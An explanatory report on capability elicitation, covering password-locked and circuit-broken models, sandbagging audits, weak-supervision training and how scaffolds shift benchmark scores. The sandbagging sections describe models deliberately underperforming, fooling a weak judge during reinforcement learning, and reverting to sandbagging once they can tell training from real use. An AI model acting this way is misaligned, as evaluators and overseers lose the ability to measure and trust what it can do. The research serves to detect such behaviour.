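Compaction can also remove the rules of a test from the model's context. In one benchmark, the model had to recreate a program without copying the original, going online or building on someone else's code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. A model that has lost the rule against copying may copy the original, and the score won't show it, so evaluators who use long sessions need to check how the model succeeded.

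## Tests on models trained to hide an ability

When a search for better prompts fails, the model may already have been performing as well as it can, or the search may have missed a prompt that works. With an ordinary model, testers can't tell which, because nobody knows the highest score it could reach. Some researchers therefore train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, then test which methods recover the ability without it.

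These experiments also help researchers study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could train a model to sandbag so that it passes a safety evaluation, or a model might sandbag without anyone intending it to. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without being instructed to.

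### How a password lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the method. They trained a strong model to respond to each question in two ways:

- without the password, it imitates the answers of a much weaker model;
- with the password, it gives the answers of a strong model.

The password contains no information about the task, so a good score with it can't come from a solution in the prompt. If *A* is accuracy, the share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is

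recovery = (*A*(method) − *A*(locked)) / (*A*(password) − *A*(locked))

Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks without the password and 60% with it. A prompt that raises the score to 50% has recovered (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 75%, of the performance that the training hid.

A password lock works only if the training that creates it is strong enough. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that after 300 steps of light training, a model behaved like an average of its locked and unlocked versions. With stronger training, the password restored the original behaviour almost perfectly.

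### The first experiments

Greenblatt and colleagues took models with about 7 billion weights and locked their ability to program, solve competition mathematics problems, answer multiple-choice questions and explain errors in code. They then tried to unlock these abilities by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning, like other retraining, is not part of the elicitation gap, but it shows which abilities a search for prompts could have missed.

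On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information and is easy to memorise. On code errors, fine-tuning never reached the score the model got with the password, probably because the model couldn't imitate the example explanations well.

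The quality of the examples mattered too. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model often ended up well below its score with the password, however many examples it was given. This is a problem for evaluators if the model they are testing is better at the task than anyone who could write the examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This recovered most of the programming ability, but it worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one. The locked model then almost never reached a correct solution, so training had little to reinforce.

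This study provides little evidence about prompts, because its locks had no special protection against them. A fair test needed a lock that was harder to break.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

In *The Elicitation Game*, published in 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared three kinds of elicitation on multiple-choice questions and programming:

- **Prompting:** testers add worked examples, for instance, or write the first words of the model's answer for it, which is called prefilling.
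- **Activation steering:** testers change the numbers passing through the network while it runs, without changing its weights.
- **Fine-tuning:** testers train the model further.

The tests used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind with a second layer of protection, called circuit breaking. This extra training pushes the network's internal state away from its usual values whenever the password is missing, so the lock disrupts the computation itself instead of only changing the final answer.

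On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who used only prompts would have found these models' multiple-choice ability but wrongly concluded that they couldn't program.

Niyigaba and colleagues later tested the same two kinds of model, built from a general "base" version and an instruction-following version of Mistral, an open model. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, but a locked model can score lower because it was trained to choose wrong answers.

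| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small added set of weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

The circuit-broken base model scored 61% with a prefilled answer, but when given five worked examples it did about as well as guessing. A tester who tried only the worked examples would have missed the ability.

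Prompting beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the earlier studies but may be explained by the number of training examples. The main fine-tuning results in this paper used four examples. If these tests used as few, they used far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. The table is therefore weak evidence that prompting works better than fine-tuning with enough examples.

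Niyigaba and colleagues also instructed ordinary models to answer wrongly and tried to overcome the instruction. On MMLU, five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73%, while fine-tuning a small set of added weights raised it to 57%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the examples raised the score only from 17% to 20%, while fine-tuning raised it to 74%. With Mistral-24B, the examples lowered the score from 24% to 16%, while fine-tuning raised it to 65%. The test is artificial, because an evaluator could delete such an instruction, but it shows that a prompt's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another.

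### What a failed prompt search shows

A failure to find an ability is only as informative as the method is reliable. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and their prompts would reveal the ability 60% of the time if it were there. If the prompts find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is still

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If a method reveals such abilities 95% of the time, the same failure would reduce the chance to about 5%. These rates are invented, and real rates vary too much between models and tasks for any single figure to be right. Still, given the experiments, a rate near 95% is hard to defend for prompting alone.

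Most of the prompts in these experiments were simple and fixed, so an automatic search might do better. Unlocking a model also doesn't always require the exact password. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) replayed the internal activity that a password produces in the network, which has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt. A wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one, and part of the password recovered part of the ability.

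Another result is less encouraging for automatic search. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) gradually moved an internal value in one small model from its locked setting to its unlocked one. Accuracy barely changed until the value was about 60% of the way there, then rose sharply. If prompts act on a lock in the same way, an optimiser like GEPA would discard prompts that were getting closer to unlocking the ability, because it keeps a revised prompt only when the score rises.

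### A second look at steering

The same threshold may explain why steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the network's internal values, which may not be enough to cross the threshold. Le and colleagues instead set those values to what they would be in an honest run. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered on average between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. On the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 94% and 99% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for a Gemma model.

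These figures overstate what an evaluator could achieve, because the method needs examples of honest behaviour to copy, and Le and colleagues used the password to get them. When they built this reference without the password, recovery was only about 28%.

The method used to hide an ability also affects how easily it can be recovered. Tan and colleagues used prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make models sandbag, then edited a single layer of the network. This passed their threshold of 70% recovery in 28 of 33 runs, but the same edit failed in all 15 runs with circuit-broken models. Even fine-tuning doesn't always recover a hidden ability. In Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, it recovered no more than 19%.

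### When testers don't know which models are sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic made the test more realistic by having one team hide abilities and another look for them. The first team produced two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, some with distracting habits such as switching languages while reasoning. The second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models.

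The team classified only one of the five models correctly and named Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, as the only model fit for release. Prompts caused much of the confusion. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting unusually large gains from the sandbaggers. But some harmless models gained more than Cedar did.

In a second phase, the team could fine-tune the models. After training on a single correct solution, Cedar scored higher than it had with the password, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. The other sandbagger, Oak, hid its ability only on security exercises, and the team ran out of time to train it on one. When Taylor and colleagues did so later, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

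That gain is hard to interpret because Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points. The other 22 points may be ability that the password didn't bring out, or something the model learned from the example. The score with the password therefore shows how much the first team hid, but the model can score higher.

Tic-tac-toe is a clearer case of learning. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from its training example. After fine-tuning, scores rose to nearly 100% in most cases, including for harmless models. When fine-tuning or a prompt raises a score, evaluators need to check whether it supplied the solution.

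Oak's password was a two-space indent in the tool descriptions. The model did well with that layout and badly with the usual four-space indent. An evaluator could have tried hundreds of prompts in the same scaffold and missed the password, but might have unlocked the model by accident by switching scaffolds.

### When nobody can provide good examples

Fine-tuning on correct solutions is harder when the model is better at the task than its testers. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to sandbag on mathematics, science and programming, then tried to recover its performance using weaker models to provide examples and judge its answers.

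The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports that fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini recovered 85% to 94% of the lost performance. With answers from a much weaker model, recovery on mathematics fell to 40%. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weaker judge. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with the much weaker supervisor, because fine-tuning made the model attempt correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them.

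The combined method was much less effective when the model could tell whether it was in training. Recovery with the very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. The model could answer correctly during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Ryd and colleagues conclude that training is reliable only if the model can't distinguish it from real use.

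### How closely a planted lock resembles a real hidden ability

An ability that was deliberately locked may be easier to recover than one that is naturally hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform well on the task before or while locking them, so the models already had the full skill and later fine-tuning may only have had to activate it. To test this, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked later, though the total was still small.

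But an ability that was deliberately hidden can also be harder to recover. The model has been trained to give wrong answers, and circuit breaking makes that behaviour resistant to elicitation. An ability that ordinary training left unused doesn't have this obstacle, so a clearer instruction may be enough to bring it out. The poor results for prompting on some circuit-broken models therefore don't show that prompts usually miss ordinary abilities.

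A model that sandbags for its own reasons could differ from both. It might have to work out when to underperform, and testers could then catch it by reading its chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues' models didn't need to reason about this because training had built in the behaviour. But a model that understood what the testers were doing might resist elicitation in ways that a password-locked model can't. Most of these experiments also used short tasks with clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about sandbagging on long projects, where a model has many more chances to make a plausible mistake.

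## Evidence from leaderboards and published scores

A leaderboard pools scores for many models, scaffolds and benchmarks, so it covers far more combinations than most single experiments. Princeton researchers run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which has nine benchmarks ranging from web browsing to scientific programming. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that producing its scores cost about $40,000. Researchers can use such data to check whether a scaffold that helps one model also helps others, and whether a pattern on one benchmark recurs on others.

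The main weakness of such data is that nobody assigned the scaffolds at random. If people mostly run scaffold X with strong models and scaffold Y with weak ones, X will have the higher average score even if the two are equally good. Comparing one model's scores with both scaffolds avoids this problem, but there may be few such pairs. In the HAL data that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* used, only two of the 24 models that attempted a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified did so with both scaffolds, and only one of 13 did on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems.

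HAL usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with a specialist one that suits the benchmark. The specialist scaffold may do better because of its design or because its developers fitted it to those tasks. HAL also ran most combinations only once. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks out of 15. HAL's benchmarks are larger, so luck matters less there, but a single pair of scores is still weak evidence.

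### Gains for some models, losses for others

Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's scores and costs for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Their baseline was HAL's generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. For example, it searches the web by writing and running a program.

Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy above this baseline, although some used many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, which consists of data-analysis tasks from scientific research, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching to a scaffold called Open Deep Research made some models cheaper and more accurate, but made others less accurate, more expensive or both. Kendall's tau between the models' GAIA rankings under the two scaffolds was only 0.17, so about 58%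 of pairs of models kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the rankings were largely the same with either scaffold.

In the strongest cases in the analysis, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in these cases would cut the price by as much as two years of progress would.

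That comparison uses price-performance frontiers, which show the best accuracy any model reached at each price with a given scaffold. A hundredfold gap can therefore be between two different models, and the saving for any one model may be smaller. Still, a large effect on cost fits the controlled experiment by Vats and Golev, in which the choice of scaffold affected token use much more than success rates.

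### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. This result comes from a regression, which they built up in steps. They began with

log(*A* / (1 − *A*)) = *b* + *c* × log(price) + error

where *A* is accuracy and *b* is a separate constant for each benchmark. The expression on the left, called the logit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%, because the last few tasks on a benchmark are often the hardest.

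This equation had an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that price and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation, after a penalty for the number of variables. Gundlach and colleagues then added a constant for each model, which raised the adjusted R². Replacing those constants with one for each scaffold raised it more. Adding both sets, in either order, gave similar results.

The regression controls for price, and stronger models usually cost more, so the price term accounts for part of their advantage. Suppose that a tenfold higher price typically goes with a rise in accuracy from 50% to 70%. If one model costs ten times as much as another and scores 70% instead of 50%, the regression attributes the whole 20-point difference to price and none of it to the model's own constant. A scaffold that wastes tokens without changing accuracy, however, gets a large constant. This is the right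 calculation for someone buying AI services, but an evaluator who wants to know the highest score a model can reach would leave price out.

The equation also gives scaffolds an advantage, because most of them appear on only one benchmark and their constants can fit that benchmark closely. A model must have the same constant on every benchmark, even if it is good at programming and bad at browsing.

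The result also depends on which models were sampled. Eighteen frontier models probably differ less from one another than a wider selection would, so there is less variation for the model constants to explain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. They call the work a first pass, and had Claude Opus carry out the analysis under their guidance.

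*Agent Evaluation Reliability* examines the same leaderboard using the result of each task instead of average scores, and leaves price out. It covers 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort separately) and 13 scaffolds. The analysis gives about even odds that scaffolds differ more than models in overall performance. The claim that scaffolds matter more than models may therefore be true of value for money on HAL, but there is no good evidence that it is true of accuracy. The analysis does give an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which particular tasks they help to solve.

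### Stable rankings and shifting scores

Ndzomga seems to reach the opposite conclusion about rankings. The study covers 33 scaffolds, more than 70 model configurations and eight benchmarks, and finds that when scaffolds change, absolute scores shift but rank order remains stable. Twenty-three of the scaffolds come from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. The other seven benchmarks come from HAL and have two scaffolds each.

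The study aimed to save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga treated each combination of model and scaffold as one agent and tried several ways of choosing a subset of tasks. The best method kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. To test how well a subset works for an unfamiliar scaffold, Ndzomga removed all the agents that used one scaffold, chose tasks using the other agents' results, and predicted the removed agents' scores on the full benchmark.

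With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. Predictions of the scores themselves were much worse, explaining 65% of the variation, down from 90% when the tasks could be chosen using other agents with the same scaffold. On one benchmark of web tasks, the predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent, yet the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90. This can happen when a new scaffold helps with tasks outside the subset, because all its agents then score higher than predicted but keep their order.

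Both findings can be true because they concern different rankings. Ndzomga compares an agent's rank on some of the tasks with its rank on all of them, using the same scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues compare a model's rank with one scaffold to its rank with another. In this invented example, two models each run with two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 40% |
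| Model B | 50% | 60% |

A shorter test might give the same four agents scores of 62%, 33%, 41% and 55% (reading across the rows). Every score is wrong, but the order is right: A with scaffold 1 is first and A with scaffold 2 is last. The right order still doesn't show which model is better, because A scores higher with scaffold 1 and B scores higher with scaffold 2.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures both kinds of stability on HAL. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would come out the same with new tasks, and, for models, with new scaffolds too. For combinations of model and scaffold, it ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 across the benchmarks, but for the models alone it ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. The formula for models is

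reliability = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₜ/*t* + *V*ₘₛ/*k* + *V*ₑ/(*tk*))

Here *t* is the number of tasks and *k* the number of scaffolds. *V*ₘ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, *V*ₘₜ comes from models being better at different tasks, *V*ₘₛ comes from models suiting different scaffolds, and *V*ₑ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the denominator but doesn't affect the third. If *V*ₘ and *V*ₘₛ are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. On the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

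These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks have only two scaffolds. They also seem to conflict with a result on CORE-Bench Hard, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that model rankings are more consistent across scaffolds on this benchmark than on any other in HAL, but Gundlach and colleagues find a negative correlation between rankings with Claude Code and rankings with the benchmark's own scaffold. The Claude Code results cover only a few closely related Claude models, so this correlation could easily be due to chance.

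Combining benchmarks improves the reliability of the model ranking more than adding tasks does. Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Combining benchmarks is probably the best use of a leaderboard, since no single experiment covers so many kinds of work.

A stable ranking is of limited use in a safety evaluation because the danger threshold is an absolute score. Ndzomga advises against using the shorter tests to make claims about absolute capability. The shorter tests also leave out the tasks that few agents have solved, which would matter most to an evaluator looking for a dangerous new ability.

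### A forecast with low and high elicitation

The two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, 33% and 62.2%, come from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They got the lower score with their own simple scaffold, which gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The higher score was the best on the public leaderboard among scaffolds known to use that model.

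A difference of 29 points on 500 tasks is far too large to be due to luck, even though 62.2% is the best of many entries. Its causes are less clear. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds often use more computation and include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation or from a method the scaffold supplies.

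They used such scores to forecast what agents would achieve by January 2026. First they fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the benchmark score. For the low-elicitation forecast, they used only the results of 17 models with their simple scaffold. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best public results.

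| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 55% | 66% |

The gap is smaller on Cybench, probably because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for it. If so, a small gap between published scores is better evidence of how hard people have tried than of what the models can do.

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a little too optimistic. *Frontier Lag* cites an average score of 80.8% over 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. By September, leading models scored between 80% and 95%, according to the software company Morph. The low forecast was much too pessimistic. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 75.2% of the tasks with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored recent advances in using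 more computation at run time. Models now reason at length even in the simplest scaffold, so some of what used to require high elicitation now happens by default.

The 33-point gap implied by the forecasts has therefore mostly not appeared on this benchmark. In Liu and Han's experiments, most pairs of scaffolds scored within five points of each other on it. One reason may be that scores have little room left to rise. Epoch AI estimates in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. Another reason may be contamination, where a model's training data include the test tasks or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because they increasingly depended on how much of it a model had seen in training. A model that remembers a solution can produce it with almost any scaffold, which would make the gap look smaller than it is on new tasks.

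Published scores on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommends, could easily mislead a reader about the effect of scaffolds. Morph lists a best score of 61.5% in tests with standardised scaffolds and 89.9% among scores that developers report. The 28-point difference looks like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the first score belongs to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the second to Claude Opus 5.5. To make models easier to compare, the SWE-bench team now runs a separate leaderboard on which every model uses the same minimal scaffold.

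### Whether the strongest models still need tuned scaffolds

If scaffolds mostly compensate for a model's weaknesses, the strongest models should gain least from them. The blogger micjm (2026) tested this idea in November in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, using data on 13 models. The data come from Ramp, a business-software company that also builds its own coding agent (InfoQ, 2026). Ramp had run each model on software tasks with its developer's native scaffold and with a generic scaffold that offers only a command line.

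micjm lists the three models that lost most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost least. The index in the table is Artificial Analysis's measure of overall ability.

| Model | Index | Native | Generic | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
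| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less. This evidence is suggestive, since a pattern this strong would arise by chance about one time in 20 if there were no relationship (*p* = 0.051). But the index explained only about 30% of the variation in the change. For example, Terra lost nine points more than Muse Wonder, although their indexes are almost the same.

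The developer may matter as much as the model's ability. The two strongest models in the table are both Anthropic's, and two of the three with the largest losses are OpenAI's. OpenAI's scaffold could have added more than Anthropic's, or OpenAI could have trained its models to rely on particular tools, and either would produce the same numbers. Thirteen models from a few companies are too few to separate these explanations.

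*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), a controlled comparison of two strong models, also found no clear overall advantage for developers' own scaffolds. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their developers' scaffolds and with a neutral one on 80 tasks, which were private to reduce the risk of contamination. Opus scored 1.25 points lower with its developer's scaffold and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, both well within the margin of error. The average for Opus may hide opposite effects, because its developer's scaffold was nine points behind on repairs to existing software and 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. However, Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs another test.

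Outside software work, the evidence is less favourable to the idea. Starace found the largest gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions, and Gundlach and colleagues saw exceptionally high scores for Claude models with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. They speculate that Anthropic may train its models and its scaffold to work together, though their data can't show this. A plain scaffold with a command line is probably a reasonable default for current top models on coding tasks. It is risky for other models, since Luna, Terra and Grok lost nearly ten points with it, and an evaluator can't safely assume it suits a new model without testing at least one alternative.

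### Gaps caused by testing older models

*Frontier Lag* uses the term "publication elicitation gap" for a different gap, the one between the AI systems a paper tested and the systems readers would think it was about. For example, a 2026 paper might test GPT-4o mini without tools, conclude that "AI" fails at medical diagnosis, and leave readers with the impression that the best current models fail too.

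The audit found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of them, it compared the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

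Most papers don't give the dates when they tested their models, so the audit used estimates. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and have a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The work in these papers may be more careful than most in other ways, but the headline figure depends heavily on the estimated dates.

Neither figure measures an elicitation gap, because both compare different models. The audit does cover prompts, tools and reasoning settings, but only by checking whether articles report them. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on or off. An illustration in the paper estimates that a poor scaffold leaves a model with 53% of its performance, but the two scores behind that estimate also come from different versions of Claude. Retesting the old model with a better scaffold would show how much the original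 prompt and tools had held it back, but finding out whether the paper's conclusion about AI is still true would require testing a newer model.

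## Case reports of large gains

A leaderboard covers many models but seldom explains a particular score. In a case report, someone changes the prompt or scaffold of one model and describes what happened, so readers can often see why the score rose. Three well-known reports, on puzzle games, mathematical proofs and computer security, describe gains much larger than most in controlled experiments.

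### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, divides the benchmark's puzzle games into 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

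OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's low score to the official scaffold. With that scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. After OpenAI changed two settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the same games and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

One setting retains the private reasoning that Sol writes before each reply. The official scaffold discarded this text after every move, so on the next turn Sol saw its past moves and any notes in its replies, but not its earlier reasoning. For example, if Sol worked out that pushing a blue block onto a blue square opens a door but didn't write that rule in its reply, it would have to work it out again.

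The other setting is context compaction. The official scaffold deleted the oldest messages once a session passed 175,000 characters, while OpenAI's version summarised them. Each screen in these games is a grid of 64 by 64 (4,096) cells, so at one character per cell a session holds only about 42 screens. One late level in a public game takes people about 50 actions, so a model that played it as efficiently as a person would lose the beginning of the level before reaching the end.

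OpenAI gives only the combined result, so the contribution of each setting is unclear. The improvement also looks larger than it would if ARC-AGI-3 didn't square efficiency. For a player who finished every level, going from 13.3 to 38.3 would mean raising efficiency from 36% to 62% of the human level, or using about 41% fewer actions. But Sol also finished more levels, and it completed all six in one game where no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

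This gain does well on the four tests for telling a revealed ability from an added one. The settings contain no information about the games, so they can't supply a solution. Sol also wrote less text than before, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain. OpenAI measured the gain on public games, but two general settings leave little opportunity to fit the scaffold to those games.

Transfer to other developers' models is less certain, because OpenAI trained its models to use their earlier reasoning and other developers may not have done so. Salle and colleagues found that removing earlier reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's performance on research papers but not Claude Opus 4.6's.

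### Why ARC Prize used a plain scaffold

The official scaffold gave every model the same few sentences of instructions and no tools. The instructions stated that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. A model could therefore keep a plan only by writing it in its reply.

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives two reasons for this design. A common scaffold makes scores comparable across companies. It also keeps the scaffold designer's intelligence from affecting the score, since the benchmark is meant to test how a model handles problems nobody prepared it for. To show how far a scaffold can distort a public score, the foundation released one that gets 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

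The objection to prepared solutions is strong against scaffolds built for these games, but it hardly applies to OpenAI's settings, because the company also uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. According to the technical report, the most general scaffold ideas can be expected to become part of the models, as chain of thought did when OpenAI released o1.

Keeping results comparable is a better reason to leave the settings out. The settings depend on features of OpenAI's own interface, and ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that the interface retains. Still, a common scaffold isn't neutral if it deletes something that only some companies' models were trained to use.

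The right scaffold depends on what the score is for. A researcher comparing general problem-solving across companies' models has good reason to prefer the plain one. An evaluator who wants to know what people could do with Sol should use OpenAI's settings, because any customer can turn them on.

### GPT-6 Astra with both scaffolds

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter scaffold retains the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for each level of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

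| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

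Astra's best score was 37 points higher with the adapter than with the other scaffold. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, but Astra scored more than 35 points higher with the adapter at every level of effort, so luck can't explain the gap. Extra computation can't explain it either, because on the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the adapter.

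These results also fill a gap in OpenAI's evidence about Sol. Astra is a different model, but ARC Prize ran the comparison itself, on games outside the public set, and the same two settings again made a very large difference.

The bottom row is odd because the adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain probably came from compaction or some other difference between the scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, Astra also did better with reasoning effort set to none than to low, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the reply, which the standard scaffold keeps.

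ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result from then on. Its *Official Testing Policy* requires a clear label on each score, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference between the scaffolds. This is sensible, but readers can still miss the labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same scaffold.

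Public and semi-private scores are also easy to mix up, and there is no reliable way to convert one into the other. The technical report describes the public games as materially easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the technical report's description.

### Scaffolds built for the games

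Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds with access to only three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. The technical report gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a scaffold from Duke University and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% both with and without the scaffold.

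ARC Prize concludes that such scaffolds do well on games their designers have seen and fail on others. This example doesn't quite support that conclusion, because TR87 isn't one of the three games that the report names. If the Duke researchers hadn't seen TR87, their scaffold worked on one new game and failed completely on another. Either way, the 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screens and send valid moves, so those weren't the obstacles. The scaffold fails the transfer test. An evaluator who tried it only on BP35 would have found no elicitation gap.

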